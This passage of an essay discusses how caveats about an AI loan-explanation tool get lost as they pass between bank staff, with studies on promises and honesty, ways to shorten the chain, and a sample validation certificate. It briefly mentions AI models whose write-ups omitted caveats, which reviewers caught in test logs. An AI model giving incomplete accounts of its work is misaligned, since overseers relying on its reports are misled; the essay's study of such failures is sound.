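Those studies concern where people sign, not whether a promise helps. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested promises on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. Some made no promise, and the others each made one of 21 promises.

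| Promise | Average share of earnings reported |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| To provide honest information in the study | 85.0% |
| To provide honest information when reporting the final income from the sorting task | 89.7% |

Ten of the 21 promises significantly increased honesty, and the one that named the exact behavior had the highest average. The best result out of 21 is probably partly luck, and the researchers' correction for this made the estimated effect smaller. Still, the experiment somewhat supports asking a signer to confirm a specific act, such as "I compared the two sets of decisions", instead of general good faith.

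The participants knew exactly how much they had earned, but a compliance officer may have seen only the 92% figure. That officer could make the most specific promise of honesty, keep it, and still mislead an applicant with a short account history. The officer needs better information, which depends on the intermediaries who pass the explanation on.

### Five changes to the chain

In the earlier calculation, four people each kept the caveat about short histories with probability 0.8, so it reached the applicant 41% of the time. The bank can improve on this in several ways, but there is little direct evidence of how well these work in companies.

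A reader who receives the test log along with the summary can find a caveat that the summary left out, which is how Owen and Bye caught the omissions in the AI models' write-ups. If one final reader in four finds the missing caveat in the log, the chance that the caveat reaches a final reader rises from 41% to 56%. But logs may contain customers' data or a vendor's secrets, and an attachment that nobody opens can make a poor summary look well supported.

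**Requiring fixed wording for important caveats.** The bank can require everyone to pass on one sentence unchanged, and software can check that it is still there. If this raised each person's probability of keeping the caveat to 0.95, it would reach the end of the chain 81% of the time. In the translation experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, language models lost fewer facts when instructed not to omit or modify any detail. The drawback is that somebody must update the sentence after every new test, and a badly chosen one can mislead everyone who reads it. Many of the Hong Kong sales staff misunderstood "Authorized by SFC" even though it reached them intact. A bank should therefore test the wording on loan officers before requiring it.

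If the last reader of an explanation can question the developer who wrote it, they can bypass everyone in between. Managers' questions helped push the seed sorters to give better explanations, while the German bank's customers seldom asked questions. Answering may take less time than a bank might fear. If it rejects 2,000 applicants a month, one in 50 asks a question, and each answer takes half an hour, the developers need 20 hours a month. But applicants who have never heard of fidelity won't know to ask about it, so the loan officer may need to ask on their behalf.

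If the explanation passes through two links instead of four, the caveat arrives 64% of the time. The obvious links to cut are people who only forward the explanation. Cutting the validator would also shorten the chain, but the bank would lose its best chance of finding an error. In the triclosan experiment, most of the loss happened in the first retellings. If the same is true of a bank, the handover from developer to validator needs the most protection, and sending the validator the full evidence would be better than removing the link.

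Readers learn something from a signature only if the signer could have withheld it. Under ISAE 3000, an assessor without enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it, or withdraw where the law allows. An employee whose manager is waiting for approval has fewer options, as the emails about JPMorgan's risk model suggest. The bank could send refusals to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product, and keep the reasons with the document so that a manager can't quietly find a more willing signer. This will delay some sound products, and a nervous validator might refuse everything. To limit that, the bank can ask anyone who refuses what evidence would change their mind.

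### A certificate for the loan tool

Suppose the bank's certificate currently reads, in full, "The model's explanations are accurate." Readers can't tell from this what "accurate" means, who checked, or which applicants the claim covers. The head of validation could instead sign the following statement, whose details are again invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | For applicants with at least a year of account history, the explanation tool usually reaches the same decision as version 4 of the loan model. I do not certify that its reasons are faithful in any individual case. |
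| Check | On November 16, 2026, my team ran the tool and the model on 2,000 applications, which we picked at random from the past year. |
| Results | The two agreed in 92% of all cases, but in only 70% of the 200 cases with less than a year of history. |
| Excluded cases | Applicants with less than a year of history, and all business loans, which we did not test. Before the bank sends reasons to these applicants, a validator must rerun the loan model with changed inputs. |
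| Whose word I relied on | The lead developer told me that the developers had not used these 2,000 applications to build the tool. I did not check this. |
| What voids this certificate | Any change to the model or the tool, or a month in which more than 15% of applicants have less than a year of history. Otherwise it expires on May 16, 2027. |

The claim is narrower than the old one because the test compared decisions, not reasons.

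The sample sizes let readers judge how precise the percentages are. With 200 cases, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true rate could easily be 65% or 75% but is very unlikely to be 92%.

The 15% limit covers a change in who applies, which nobody would see by examining the tool. One applicant in ten now has a short history. If the bank's advertising to students raised that share to half, overall agreement would fall to about 82%, even if the tool worked as before. At a 15% share, agreement would still be just under 91%, so the bank would have time to test again.

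Naming the developer shows readers which part of the evidence nobody checked. The validator remains just as responsible for the conclusion, as an auditor does when using a specialist.

The certificate is too long for a cover sheet, so the bank should also set a standard short version that a loan officer can act on without reading the rest: "Validated for personal loan applicants with at least a year of account history. For all others, rerun the loan model."

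### Will anybody read the limits?

Carefully stated limits can become boilerplate. UBS's standard risk warnings did little to prepare clients for their losses. Every limited assurance report must say, in much the same words, that its assurance is substantially lower, so regular readers may stop noticing. The staff who write certificates can also lose sight of their purpose. In testimony to Congress, Lawrence Cunningham (2025) argued that companies under Sarbanes-Oxley may design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work. A bank could likewise fill in every row of the new certificate without changing its letters.

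A general warning such as "you could lose money" doesn't help a client choose between two strategies, and no test could show it to be wrong. Another validator can test the 70% figure by repeating the comparison, and the bank can use the figure to identify applicants who need a second check. A program can hold back every letter to an applicant with less than a year of history until a validator has rerun the model, so the bank doesn't have to rely on people reading the figure.

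Modest evidence links more informative reports to better work. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* found that new British requirements for what auditors and audit committees report were associated with better audits, with no significant added cost. This is only an association, and it doesn't show which part of the new reports made the difference.

Specific limits can become boilerplate too. If next year's certificate also gives 70%, a reader may wonder whether the validator tested the tool again or copied the old figure, which is one reason to include the test date and the number of cases. Signers may also protect themselves by adding so many exclusions that readers miss the one that matters. The bank can test whether the limits are clear by giving the certificate to a few loan officers and asking which applicants need a second check. If they can't answer,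 the validator should shorten it.

A validator may want less precision than the bank does. It is hard to prove that an explanation was wrongly called "accurate", but anyone who reruns the test can show that 92% should have been 85%. If the bank punishes validators for such corrections, they will probably go back to writing vague certificates.
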